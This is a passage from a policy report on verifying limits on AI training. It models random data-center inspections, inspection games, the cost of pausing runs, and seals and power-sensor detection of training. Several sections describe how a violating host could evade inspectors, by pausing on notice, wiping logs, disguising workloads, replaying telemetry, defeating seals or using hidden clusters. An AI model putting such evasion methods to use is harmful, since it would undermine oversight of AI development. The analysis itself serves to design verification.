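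An alarm could first require the host to send that day's job records, and inspectors would travel only if the records did not explain the reading. If this resolved 95 percent of the false alarms, about 18 unnecessary visits a year would remain across the 100 sites. The host would learn of a possible inspection from the request, so the request would have to come with an immediate freeze on the site's records.

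A host could also set off alarms on purpose while doing nothing forbidden. After several pointless visits, governments might take the next alarm less seriously, and the host would know how sensitive the system is and how fast inspectors arrive. One defence is for an alarm to raise the odds of a visit without guaranteeing one. The host would then learn less from each response, but a real violation might go uninspected for longer.

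The parties would still have to agree on the limits. Daley expects disputes over how large a run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run spread over several sites. More efficient training methods would also make any fixed limit out of date. He warns that opponents could cite every imaginable way around the limit as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. In the nuclear test talks, opponents of a ban argued similarly that a state might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but their argument relied on the assumptions most favourable to the cheater.

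With automatic triggers, governments therefore have much of the political argument when they negotiate the limits instead of when a suspicion arises. That is probably an improvement, because they can argue about a limit before they know whose data center will exceed it. They will want to renegotiate the limits after the first embarrassing alarm, so the agreement should set when the limits can change and keep the old ones in force until then. Someone must also be able to call an inspection when no instrument has raised an alarm, because the proposed network might miss a hidden cluster with its own power supply and no connection to a monitored site.

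## The odds that a random inspection catches a run

The third premise of the case against inspections is that more visits add little to the chance of detection. Testing it requires knowing how often inspectors come, how long the run lasts and how likely a single visit is to produce evidence.

### From one morning's draw to a whole run

Suppose the verifier draws lots every morning, as described earlier, and visits a given site on one day in 30 on average. Suppose also that each visit has a 20 percent chance of finding evidence. The chance that inspectors come on a particular day and find something is then 1/30 × 0.2, or 1 in 150. To finish the illustrative 100-day run undetected, the host has to get through 100 such days in a row:

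(149/150)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51

The verifier therefore has about a 49 percent chance of detecting the run. If inspectors can come at any moment instead of once a day, the calculation becomes

chance of at least one detection = 1 − e^(−λ × T × d)

Here λ is the inspection rate, T is the length of the run, d is the chance that one visit finds evidence, and e is about 2.718. The product λ × T is the expected number of visits, which in this case is 100/30, or about 3.33. There is a 4 percent chance that no inspector comes during the run.

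The table applies the formula to a 100-day run. The first row uses the quota discussed earlier of seven visits a year for ten sites.

| Average gap between visits to a site | Expected visits | d = 0.2 | d = 0.05 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 0.19 | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 days | 3.33 | 49% | 15% | 0% |
| 10 days | 10 | 86% | 39% | 0% |
| 3 days | 33.3 | 99.9% | 81% | 0% |

The third premise is correct only in the last column, where d is zero and more visits don't improve the odds. Even with a 5 percent chance per visit, a verifier that came every three days would probably find the run, although few hosts would accept so many inspections. A 90 percent chance of detection requires 11.5 visits in 100 days if d is 0.2, and 46 if d is 0.05.

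The values 0.2 and 0.05 are assumptions, since no inspections of this kind have taken place. The formula also treats every day of the run alike. If the agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the illustrative run crosses it after about 29 days, and evidence from an earlier visit cannot prove that the run crossed it. Counting only the remaining 71 days lowers the chance of detection from 49 percent to 38 percent. A visit can also find traces after the run has ended. If the evidence survives for another 90 days, the chance rises to 66 percent, but some of those detections would come after the host had the finished model.

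With one visit every 30 days and a 20 percent chance of catching the run at each visit, detection takes an average of 150 days, which is longer than the run.

### Live detection and traces

A visit can succeed because the run is still on the chips, or because the host has stopped it but left evidence. If c is the chance of finding the run live and t is the trace detection probability, then

d = c + (1 − c) × t

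A prepared host can stop a run within the warning time of any existing inspection regime, so c is close to zero and d is nearly equal to t.

Mistakes could raise c a little. The operator on duty might misunderstand the order, or the software might restart the job automatically. If one visit in 20 caught the run live because of such mistakes, the verifier would have a 15 percent chance of detecting it over 100 days even if the host left no traces. With a trace detection probability of 0.2, the total chance would rise from 49 percent to 55 percent. The verifier can't plan on these mistakes, though, and a host that has practised would make fewer.

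### When one clean visit predicts the next

The formula is valid only if each visit is an independent chance to find something. This is doubtful, because a host that has removed the evidence before one visit can use the same method before the next.

Suppose one host in five has made a mistake that any inspector would notice, such as forgetting a set of storage logs, and the other four have made none. The first visit still has a 20 percent chance of success. But if it finds nothing, later visits will find nothing either, because the host must be a careful one. The chance of detection over the whole run is 0.2 × 0.96, or 19 percent, and more visits cannot raise it above 20 percent. In a milder case, half of all hosts have a 40 percent chance of being caught on each visit and the other half have none. The average is again 20 percent, but the chance of detection over 100 days is 37 percent.

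If d differs between hosts and the verifier puts the average into the formula, the result is always too high, because some of the extra visits are wasted on hosts that were never going to be caught.

Hosts can also learn which records inspectors ask for during a visit. If this halves the chance of detection at each later visit, from 20 percent to 10 and then 5, three visits have a combined 32 percent chance of detecting the run, compared with 49 percent if the chance stays at 20 percent.

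Inspectors can learn from repeated visits too, by checking whether the host's earlier explanations still hold. A false account becomes harder to maintain as it gets longer. The verifier can also vary its methods, for example by interviewing engineers on one visit and examining storage drives on the next. A script that deletes logs doesn't erase what engineers remember, so different kinds of checks are more independent of each other than repeats of the same check.

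### Choosing among sites

A fixed number of visits gives less certainty about each site as the number of sites grows. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) uses the example of nuclear inspections in Germany, which had 16 on-site stores for spent reactor fuel. Plans agreed between the IAEA and its European counterpart, EURATOM, implied that each store should have at least a 20 percent chance of an unannounced visit every year. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that four visits a year give each store a chance of about 21 percent, or 25 percent if the inspectors never go to the same store twice. They note that the plans gave no reason for choosing 20 percent.

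If a host has 40 data centers instead of ten, the 122 visits a year mentioned earlier reach each one every 120 days instead of every 30. With d at 0.2, the chance of detecting a 100-day run at one of them falls from 49 percent to 15 percent. Spreading the visits over four times as many sites lowers the chance as much as cutting the trace detection probability to a quarter.

An inspectorate with the IAEA's workload could visit about 240 data centers once every 30 days, based on Baker's figure of 2,900 field inspections a year. He cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centers worldwide, only some of which would have advanced AI chips. A data center inspection might take more people or more days than a typical nuclear one.

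A run that uses several sites at once is easier to detect. If eight of the host's 40 sites take part, the inspectors can expect to make a total of 6.7 visits to those eight in 100 days, and the chance of detection rises to 74 percent. This assumes that a visit to any of the eight is as informative as a visit to a site that hosts the whole run. It also assumes that the visits are independent, which is unlikely if the same team has cleaned up all eight sites.

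For an undeclared cluster, which the draw leaves out, the inspection rate is zero, and the formula gives zero however good the inspectors are.

The verifier could visit the largest sites more often, since only they can finish a large run quickly by themselves. But it should leave every site some chance of a visit, or the host will know where it can train without being inspected.

### Choosing racks and records within a site

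Once inside, inspectors have to choose again, because they can't examine everything. If a site has N items, r of them contain evidence and the inspectors examine n at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the r is

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With a single bad item, the result is simply n/N.

Avenhaus and Krieger apply this to the seals on spent fuel casks. An inspector needs about five minutes per seal and has two to three hours for checking them in a one-day visit, enough for 24 to 36 seals. If one seal out of 100 is broken, the chance of finding it is 24 to 36 percent. If five are broken, an inspector who checks 30 seals has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one.

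A large training run resembles the second case because it involves so many machines. Suppose a host owns 12,500 servers and used 1,250 of them for the illustrative run. If inspectors pick 22 at random, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of them took part. But unlike a broken seal, a server that took part shows no outward sign of it. If examining such a server has only a 1 percent chance of revealing what it did, inspectors who examine 22 servers have a 2 percent chance of finding evidence. They would need to examine about 223 to reach 20 percent. These figures assume that the host made its mistakes separately on each machine. If one program wiped all the servers in the same way, examining 223 would be hardly better than examining one.

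For a long run, the inspectors' main difficulty is therefore recognizing the evidence they see, whether they are examining job records or servers.

Combining different checks raises the chance of catching a run. If two checks are independent, the chance that both miss is the product of their individual chances of missing. For example, if an examination of storage drives and a round of interviews each had an independent 10 percent chance of catching a run, together they would have a 19 percent chance.

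### A game with one inspection

The calculations so far assume that the host ignores the inspectors. In reality, each side tries to anticipate the other, and game theory offers a way to study this. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis write in *On the Inspection Game* that later work often describes the same problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

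The smallest version of the game has two periods and one inspection. The host can violate the agreement once, in either period, or not at all. An undetected violation gives the host 1 and the inspector -1, and a detected one gives the host -1 and the inspector 1. If the host complies throughout, both get 0. In this game, a visit in the same period as the violation always exposes it, a visit in the other period reveals nothing, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. The host sees whether the inspector came in the first period.

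If the inspector announces the date, the host violates in the other period and gains 1 every time. If the inspector keeps the date secret, the payoffs to the inspector depend on what each side does in the first period:

| | Host complies in period 1 | Host violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits in period 1** | −1 | +1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has no visits left, so the host can violate safely in the second period. The entry below it is 0 because the inspector can still visit then, and a host that expects this will comply.

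Let p be the chance that the inspector visits in the first period. A host that complies at first gains p on average, since it can violate later whenever the visit has already happened. A host that violates immediately gains 1 − p when nobody comes and loses p when somebody does, or 1 − 2p on average. The inspector does best by making the two equal:

p = 1 − 2p, so p = 1/3

The host's expected gain is then also 1/3, compared with 1 under a schedule. By a similar calculation, the host should violate in the first period one time in three. If both sides play this way, the host succeeds four times in nine, the inspector catches it once in nine, and the host complies the other four times.

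The inspector saves the visit for the second period two-thirds of the time, because after an early visit the host can do as it likes. An annual quota of inspections has the same weakness if it runs out in September.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. With one possible violation, a penalty equal to the gain, n periods and m inspections, the host's expected gain is

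C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

For ten periods and three inspections, this gives 84/176, or 0.48. An announced schedule would again give the host 1.

Von Stengel also lets the host violate repeatedly, with a different reward each time. His example is a series of nuclear material thefts, the last of which completes a bomb. A training run has a similar structure, because its final stretches turn an unfinished model into a useful one. The inspector normally can't know how many violations have already succeeded. Von Stengel proves that the best timing of visits doesn't depend on this number, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward. An inspector in this model can therefore plan visits without knowing what happened in the periods nobody inspected.

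### Publishing the odds

An inspector can gain by announcing the odds of an inspection while keeping the dates secret. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s for a game in which both sides prefer compliance to a violation that the inspector catches. The inspector commits to using a random device, such as a roulette wheel, and tells the host its settings. In von Stengel's extension, the host then complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-period game, the host gains nothing by violating in the first period if it knows the odds of a visit then are at least one in three, but it will violate in the second period if the visit has already taken place. The daily draw described earlier is the same kind of commitment, with the advantage that the visits never run out.

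Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspections that can raise false alarms, again assuming that the inspector tells the other side its procedures. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected side still complies.

At a data center, false alarms would limit how far inspectors could raise d by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose a visit to a violator has a 20 percent chance of producing an accusation, and a visit to an honest host has a 2 percent chance. An honest host whose ten sites received 122 visits a year in total could expect two or three false accusations annually. If 5 percent of visits were to sites with a forbidden run, only about a third of accusations would be correct.

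### The same game with a run that can pause

In Dresher's and von Stengel's models, an inspector catches a violation only while it is happening. If the host can stop within the warning time, even a visit in the period of the violation finds nothing. The host then gets a payoff of 1 whatever the inspector does, so random timing works no better than a published schedule.

If the visit has a 20 percent chance of finding traces, the host still violates every time. Even when it knows inspectors will come, it has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of being caught, for an average gain of 0.6. When it has to guess the period, its average gain is 0.8. To deter the host with a visit it knows is coming, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain from success, or more than 19 times if the chance of finding traces were 5 percent.

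The chance of detection is higher over a whole run because inspectors visit several times. If that chance is 49 percent, the host has no reason to start a run when the loss from being caught would be slightly larger than the gain from success. At 15 percent, the loss would have to be about five and a half times the gain. There may be no realistic sanction that large for a state that believes the winner of an AI race will dominate its rivals.

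### Evidence that lasts until the next visit

Other models assume that a violation stays detectable once it has begun, and that the inspector tries to find it as soon as possible. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a version in which inspectors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Avenhaus and Krieger apply the idea to the German fuel stores, where a broken seal stays broken.

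At such a store, inspectors check everything at the end of each year. Without any visits in between, an operator who broke a seal just after this check would have 12 months before anyone noticed. Suppose the inspectors announce one extra visit halfway through the year and never overlook a broken seal. Whether the operator breaks a seal right after the annual check or right after the extra visit, the inspectors find it six months later.

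Avenhaus and Krieger found that a secret random date does no better than an announced one against an operator who watches for the visit and then decides when to act. They recommend announcing the visit, which they admit may seem surprising in a study of unannounced inspections. Secrecy helps only if the operator must choose the starting date in advance. The average time to detection then falls to 4.4 months with one visit. With two visits, it is 2.6 months, compared with four months for an operator who adapts.

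This result holds only if the operator cannot repair the seal. Avenhaus and Krieger did not try to model the difference between short notice and no notice, because they would have had to guess what an operator could hide during the notice period. To address this at the German stores, the IAEA planned to give 24 hours' notice where cameras were already recording the site. Inspectors would review the recordings when they arrived to see what had happened since the announcement.

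Random timing is useful to the extent that it prevents a data center's host from removing evidence. If each visit had a 20 percent chance of success with or without notice, evenly spaced visits every 30 days would detect the run 52 percent of the time, slightly more than the 49 percent for random visits, which sometimes come close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. But a host that knows the date months ahead can prepare the records and the staff. If this lowers the chance per visit to 5 percent, the evenly spaced visits detect the run only 16 percent of the time.

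### What random timing is best at finding

In a study of nuclear verification, Baker argues for short-notice, randomly timed inspections of AI data centers. Short notice makes it harder for a state to remove signs of a violation before inspectors arrive. Choosing times, places and items at random saves work and keeps the state from hiding a violation where it knows nobody will check.

He recommends this for an agreement under which states report where all their advanced AI chips are and keep certain security features in them. Inspectors would ask to see chips picked at random from the host's declaration, to check whether any were missing or altered. The agreement could require the host to keep each chip for a minimum time after delivery, so that it couldn't claim a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere.

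The number of chips that inspectors have to examine to have a probability P of finding a violation is approximately

log(1 − P) / log(1 − M/N)

where N is the total number of chips and M is the number that are missing or altered. Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 a year if a serious violation involved 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it involved 10,000. If Epoch AI's estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents stood for the number of individual chips, the figure for a violation with 10,000 would be only about 3,600 each time the verifier repeated the check.

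Two hours' or even a day's notice does little to help a host hide this kind of violation, because it would have to bring back thousands of chips with the right serial numbers or repair the ones it had altered. If each visit had a 90 percent chance of exposing the violation, visits averaging one every 30 days would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it within 100 days. If each visit had a 5 percent chance of detecting traces of a paused run, the same schedule would have a 15 percent chance of detecting the run in that time.

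Baker adds that random sampling works when a violation involves many non-compliant items and not vastly more compliant ones. The illustrative run, with its ten thousand chips, seems to meet this condition only while it is running. The chips are non-compliant only because of the job they are running, so once the host stops that job, they are ordinary chips in their declared places. The firmware snapshots that Shavit proposed would let inspectors sample chips for evidence that a pause does not erase.

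## What repeated pausing costs the violator

An inspection can slow a forbidden training run without finding any sign of it. The host has to pause the run while inspectors are in the building, and a cautious host pauses it as soon as the notification arrives, to leave time to remove evidence. The run makes no progress until the inspectors leave, and the same happens at the next visit. The fourth premise of the case against inspections is that these pauses do the violator little harm.

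### How much longer the run takes

The share of training time that the host loses is

(hours halted per inspection + hours to restart) ÷ hours between notifications

and the length of the run becomes

days of computing needed ÷ (1 − share of time lost)

The table leaves out restart time because, with one inspection every 30 days (720 hours), a half-hour restart adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the loss. The first two cases use the Chemical Weapons Convention's maximum times.

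| Timetable | Hours halted | Share of time lost | Length of a 100-day run | Length if the host trains until inspectors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site, longest case | 204 | 28% | 140 days | 113 days |
| Declared site, agreed perimeter | 123 | 17% | 121 days | 113 days |
| Two hours' notice, one-day visit | 26 | 3.6% | 104 days | 103 days |

These figures are averages. In the first case, the host loses eight and a half days at each visit, so with evenly spaced visits the run takes 134 days if four visits fall within it and 142.5 days if five do. That case is also an upper limit, since a verifier is unlikely to send a challenge inspection to the same building every month.

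How often inspectors come matters as much as how long they stay. If the one-day visits came every ten days, the host would lose 11 percent of its time. If they came every three days, it would lose 36 percent, and the run would take about 157 days.

### Long notice or long visits

The longest timetable, at 204 hours, slows violators the most, but it also gives the host up to 120 hours to delete logs and brief staff before the inspectors enter.

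A large run can stop within minutes, so a bold host could keep training until the inspectors arrived and lose only the 84 hours of the inspection itself, as in the table's last column. It would then have almost no time to remove evidence. The host could also let the inspectors in early, since the Convention sets only a maximum time for access. A long notice period therefore lets the host choose between training longer and spending that time removing evidence.

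Longer visits give the host no such choice, but they take more of the inspectors' time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists labour as a main limitation of physical inspections. If 30 inspectors spent 84 hours at each of ten sites every 30 days, the verifier would need about 12,800 inspector-days a year, not counting travel and report writing. One-day visits every ten days would take about 11,000. If the host had two hours' notice of each visit, it would lose 12 percent of its time to the long visits and 11 percent to the short ones.

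The short visits give inspectors three times as many chances to find something, for similar labour and a similar delay. They are the better choice unless a team gets much less than a third as much done in one day as in three and a half days, which could happen if briefings and negotiations over access take up the first day.

### A slower run meets more inspectors

Delay also raises the chance of detection, because inspectors visit more times during a longer run. If they visit every 30 days and have a 0.2 probability of detecting traces of the run at each visit, the chance of detection rises from about 49 percent over 100 days to about 60 percent over 140.

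If the probability of detecting a trace is 0.05, the chance of catching the host rises from 15 to 21 percent. The penalty needed to deter the host then falls from about five and a half times its gain from success to just under four times.

The extra notice can easily cancel this benefit. Suppose five days of preparation let the host halve the trace detection probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The chance of detection over the 140 days is then 37 percent. If the trace detection probability stayed at 0.2 with two hours' notice and one-day visits, the chance of detection would be about 50 percent over 104 days. The longer timetable would detect more only if the trace detection probability remained above about 0.15 after the host's preparations.

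### What idle chips cost

A host that leaves its chips idle during each halt also wastes money. The table shows the cost of halting ten thousand chips, calculated in three ways.

| Price used | Per chip-hour | 26-hour halt | 123-hour halt | 204-hour halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned H100, purchase price spread over six years | $0.95 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.9 million |
| H100 on a one-year rental contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.6 million | $2.9 million | $4.8 million |
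| B300 rental, late November 2026 | $7.19 | $1.9 million | $8.8 million | $14.7 million |

The first row uses Rahman's price of about $50,000 per H100 and leaves out electricity, buildings and staff. It probably understates what the host gives up. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

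The second price comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing. This price best fits the illustrative run, whose chips are about as fast as an H100. The price for the B300, a newer NVIDIA chip that does more work per hour, comes from an index by the startup Liquid Compute, reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour a year earlier, so the cost of leaving a modern cluster idle has risen by more than half.

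A contract for a whole cluster gives a similar figure. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips. That is roughly $7.80 per chip-hour, but the exact number of chips is uncertain because the companies expanded the deal.

Pausing stretches the illustrative run from 100 days to 140, which wastes about $22 million at the H100 contract price, on top of about $56 million for the computing itself. The extra expense would matter to a small company but is minor for a state or a leading developer. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for example, costs that much about every 13 hours. The fourth premise is therefore close to true for money, but the lost weeks are a greater loss to the violator.

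### Work to fill the chips, and people to arrange it

The host can recover some of the money by running permitted work during the halt. Demand for chips was high in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reported in March that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 chips on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon can take them back at short notice. But most rentals last at least six months, so a host could not count on filling ten thousand chips for nine days.

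Permitted work also needs a believable history. If inspectors can read trustworthy job records, they will be suspicious of a customer service that began ten minutes after the notification. To avoid this, the host could keep a permitted job running all the time and expand it during visits. If that job occupied a tenth of the chips, the 140-day run would take about 155 days.

A host has another reason to keep the run small compared with the site. If the run uses a tenth of the site's chips, other work can replace it during a pause without changing the site's activity much. If it uses all of them, the host must find ten megawatts of other work within minutes. But a smaller run is slower. On 5,000 chips, the illustrative run would need 200 days of computing and take 279 days with the longest halts. At a trace detection probability of 0.2, the verifier would have an 84 percent chance of detecting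 it. Half as many chips might leave fewer traces, so the real figure could be lower.

A host with a fixed deadline would have to accept less total computation instead. After 100 days with the longest halts, the illustrative run would have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.5 × 10²⁵. That is still about 2.5 times a threshold of 10²⁵.

Every halt also needs people to give the order, switch the jobs and adjust the records. Engineers who know nothing about the violation may notice that the same job disappears whenever inspectors are due. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance per month of telling the verifier. With 50 people and a 100-day run, the chance that at least one does so is 15 percent. With 60 people and a 140-day run, it is 24 percent. The monthly rate is invented, but the risk grows with both the number of people and the length of the run.

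### How a violator might avoid the delay

A state may accept the delay, particularly if it wants a model for long-term military use. Forty days are a large part of a three-month lead over a rival but a small part of a two-year lead. The longer run would still bring more inspections and give the state's own staff more opportunities to reveal the violation.

A richer host could still finish in 100 days, despite losing 28 percent of the time, by buying about 40 percent more chips, or 4,000 on top of the original 10,000. These would cost about $200 million at Rahman's price, and the host could use them for other work afterwards. With the shortest timetable in the table, it would need only about 370 extra chips.

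The price of the extra 4,000 chips depends on whether the host can buy chips freely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 internationally. At the same mark-up, the 4,000 chips would cost more than $900 million.

Renting chips may be easier at some times than at others. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100 or H200 chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. By late November, according to The Business Times, new American restrictions on Chinese customers had left data centers in Asia with spare capacity that they were trying to sell to American buyers. But the cluster's owner would know about the deal, and any extra chips at a declared site would add to the computing that the host has to explain.

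The simplest way to avoid the delay is to train at a site that inspectors never visit. The host gets no inspection notices there, so it never has to pause and loses no time. A host that instead moves the run during each visit loses only the time the move takes. Delay at declared sites can't solve this problem and may even push violators towards hidden clusters.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to look for undeclared clusters. Data centers contain many specialized components besides the chips, so suppliers' statements and documents could reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors could also visit declared data centers during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at new plants. These methods would make a secret site more expensive to set up and riskier to keep.

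### The burden on honest operators

An honest host can leave its jobs running during an inspection, so the time a violator loses by pausing is a penalty for cheating. If the rules required every host to stop work during inspections, honest hosts would lose as much time as violators, and the delay would give no one a reason to comply.

Inspectors should therefore take as few chips out of service as they can. Removing 100 of a host's 10,000 H100s for 84 hours would cost the host about $20,000 at the contract price. Stopping all 10,000 for that long would cost about $2 million per visit, or $24 million a year with a visit every 30 days.

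The freeze on records and machines proposed earlier could cost more than the inspection, because it keeps the chips of a stopped job idle until inspectors have examined them. At the failure rate of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, an honest host's training job would probably stop within a few hours. If the inspectors then took five days to arrive, the host would lose up to $2.8 million in idle chip time. With two hours' notice, it would lose less than $50,000. A rule with a long notice period would have to let hosts save a copy of the interrupted state and then restart jobs they had already listed.

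Even a visit that stops no machines takes up the time of managers, engineers and security staff. During an OPCW challenge inspection, the host has to accompany the team at all times and classify every document before inspectors read it, according to the US Commerce Department's overview. A company with ten sites and 122 visits a year would need a sizeable permanent department for this work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes reducing the burden of inspections by first excluding as many as possible of the chips that could not support a large training run, such as those in personal computers. Inspectors could then concentrate on the companies best able to afford visits.

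Governments already impose heavier duties on some businesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that American meat producers may slaughter animals only when government inspectors are on site. However, those inspectors work for the producers' own government and don't report to a rival one.

### When delay is worth having

Delay helps the verifier most when another method is likely to expose the run but needs time. With the longest halts, the illustrative run crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 40 days instead of 29, and then takes another 99 days to finish instead of 71. After the crossing, the verifier therefore has four more weeks to prove a violation and respond before the run finishes.

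Suppose tips and national intelligence together would expose such a run after 200 days on average, with the same chance every day. The chance that they expose it is 39 percent within 100 days and 50 percent within 140. If their success is independent of what inspectors find, and the trace detection probability is 0.2, the combined chance of detection rises from 69 percent at 100 days to 80 percent at 140. Part of that increase comes from the inspections, but the delay would give the other sources more time to expose the run even if inspectors found nothing.

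Delaying a run by a few days can also matter once inspectors have found evidence. Under the Convention, the final report on a challenge inspection may take up to 30 days to reach the Executive Council. In the earlier example, where the host receives notice on day 60 of a 100-day run, the report could arrive as late as day 99. The run would finish the next day if the host had not paused. A host that had paused for the whole inspection would still have more than a week of training left, which might give governments enough time to demand that the chips stay off.

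## Seals, sensors and meters between visits

The fifth premise of the case against inspections is that nothing trustworthy records what the machines did between visits. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. They cannot watch every store of uranium all year, so they leave seals, cameras and measuring instruments and check them at the next visit. If the record has no gaps and nobody has tampered with it, they have continuity of knowledge and can rely on their earlier measurements without repeating them.

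### How nuclear inspectors keep track

The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire that an inspector has threaded through a lid or valve. The agency photographs the markings inside the cap before using it. An inspector later cuts the seal off, and specialists compare the markings with the photographs, which would reveal whether the host had substituted another seal of the same type. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time whenever someone opens the loop.

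Cameras photograph doors and storage pools at intervals too short for anyone to remove something between pictures. Other instruments, such as radiation detectors that count the fuel leaving a reactor, also run unattended. The devices sign their data with a secret key inside a sealed case, so a picture that the host has altered no longer matches its signature. A valid signature does not prove that the camera was pointing at the real scene, so inspectors also check the camera's housing and position.

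Batteries keep the instruments running through a power cut. If a seal breaks or the record has a gap, inspectors ask for an explanation and measure the contents again. Where the material is hard to reach, the IAEA often uses two independent systems, so that one failure does not break continuity of knowledge.

Inspectors can make up for a gap in monitoring by measuring again only if what they need to measure is still there. In June 2022 Iran removed cameras that the IAEA had used to monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at declared plants, but they could not establish how many Iran had built in total. The agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge.

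Every gap in a data center is like this, because a finished computation leaves nothing to measure. The verifier and the host could agree to count each gap as if the chips had been training at full speed. For the ten thousand chips of the illustrative run, gaps totaling 29 days would use up a 10²⁵ threshold, and three days would use up the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit. A host would then gain little by breaking the instruments, and an honest host would have a reason to repair them quickly.

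### What a seal can prove

A tamper-proof device would be impossible to open or alter. A tamper-evident device can be opened, but opening it leaves a sign that an inspector can find. Seals are only meant to be tamper-evident, since anyone with pliers can cut the wire.

Over several years, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 types of seal. It found that a practised person could defeat them with simple tools, often within minutes, without leaving signs that a routine check would reveal. Inspectors who knew what to look for could have caught many of the attacks, so training inspectors may help as much as buying better seals.

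For these reasons, Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, treats seals as helpful but never as the only defence. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that they can detect tampering by a highly capable state, so he assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the monitoring equipment while it is in use.

### The same instruments in a data center

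| Instrument | What it records | How a pause would appear | What it cannot see | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on racks and unused network ports | Whether anyone opened a rack or added a cable | Not at all | Changes in software or switch settings | In use elsewhere for decades |
| Cameras at doors and in aisles | Movements of people and equipment | Not at all, unless someone carries out drives or servers | Anything staff do by remote command | In use elsewhere for decades |
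| Power meters | Power use and how it fluctuates | A drop in power, or a new pattern if another job starts | The purpose of the work | Meters are ordinary products; recognising training is experimental |
| Taps on outside network links | Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving | A change in traffic, with earlier fingerprints unaffected | Work whose results stay inside | Pilot systems under construction |
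| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Nothing, since they only restrict traffic | Not at all, but the run is just as slow after it restarts | Training methods that need little communication | Proposed, but not tested against a determined host |

Seals and cameras protect the other instruments and show whether chips have left the building, but they cannot detect a training run, whether or not it pauses. Under an agreement that limited the size of clusters, seals on network ports would also help enforce that limit directly.

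Maintenance would make it hard to keep racks sealed. At the failure rate of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, ten thousand chips would have nearly four hardware faults a day, and some repairs would require opening a rack. If each of those repairs broke a seal, inspectors would find dozens of broken seals at every monthly visit, and a suspicious opening would not stand out. The host would have to open racks on camera and record which part it replaced, and someone the verifier trusts would have to fit the new seal.

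### Recognising training from the power supply

An ordinary power reading cannot separate training from serving customers. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether finer measurements could.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second. A program then tried to tell from a five-second recording whether the chip was training a model, serving one or doing something else. Training was easiest to recognise when the optimizer updated the parameters, a step that a chip only serving a model never performs. The chip draws less power for a moment during this step, probably because the speed of the memory limits the update.

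The probe belongs to the verifier, and the host's software cannot change what it measures. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. This is cheaper and worked on nine types of chip, but a host that controls the software could replay old readings, so the method needs protected hardware that does not yet exist. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explored how to avoid relying on untrustworthy readings by timing a chip's responses to test calculations and memory requests, which can indicate that the chip is busy with something else.

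Programs that learn to detect AI training from examples may miss a disguise that was not among the examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead used a program that learned only what the declared work looked like, including an idle chip, and flagged anything else. It needed no examples of forbidden work, and a host trying to evade detection would have to imitate the declared job closely.

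| Experiment | Material | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% of recordings classified correctly | Four disguises; at least 99% of training detected for three, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types; 1,404 runs | 98.2% classified correctly | 20 families of disguise; 43–87% accuracy on the hardest |
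| Kimpson | One H200; 23.4 hours of recordings with one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Five disguises; at least 99.9% of training detected |

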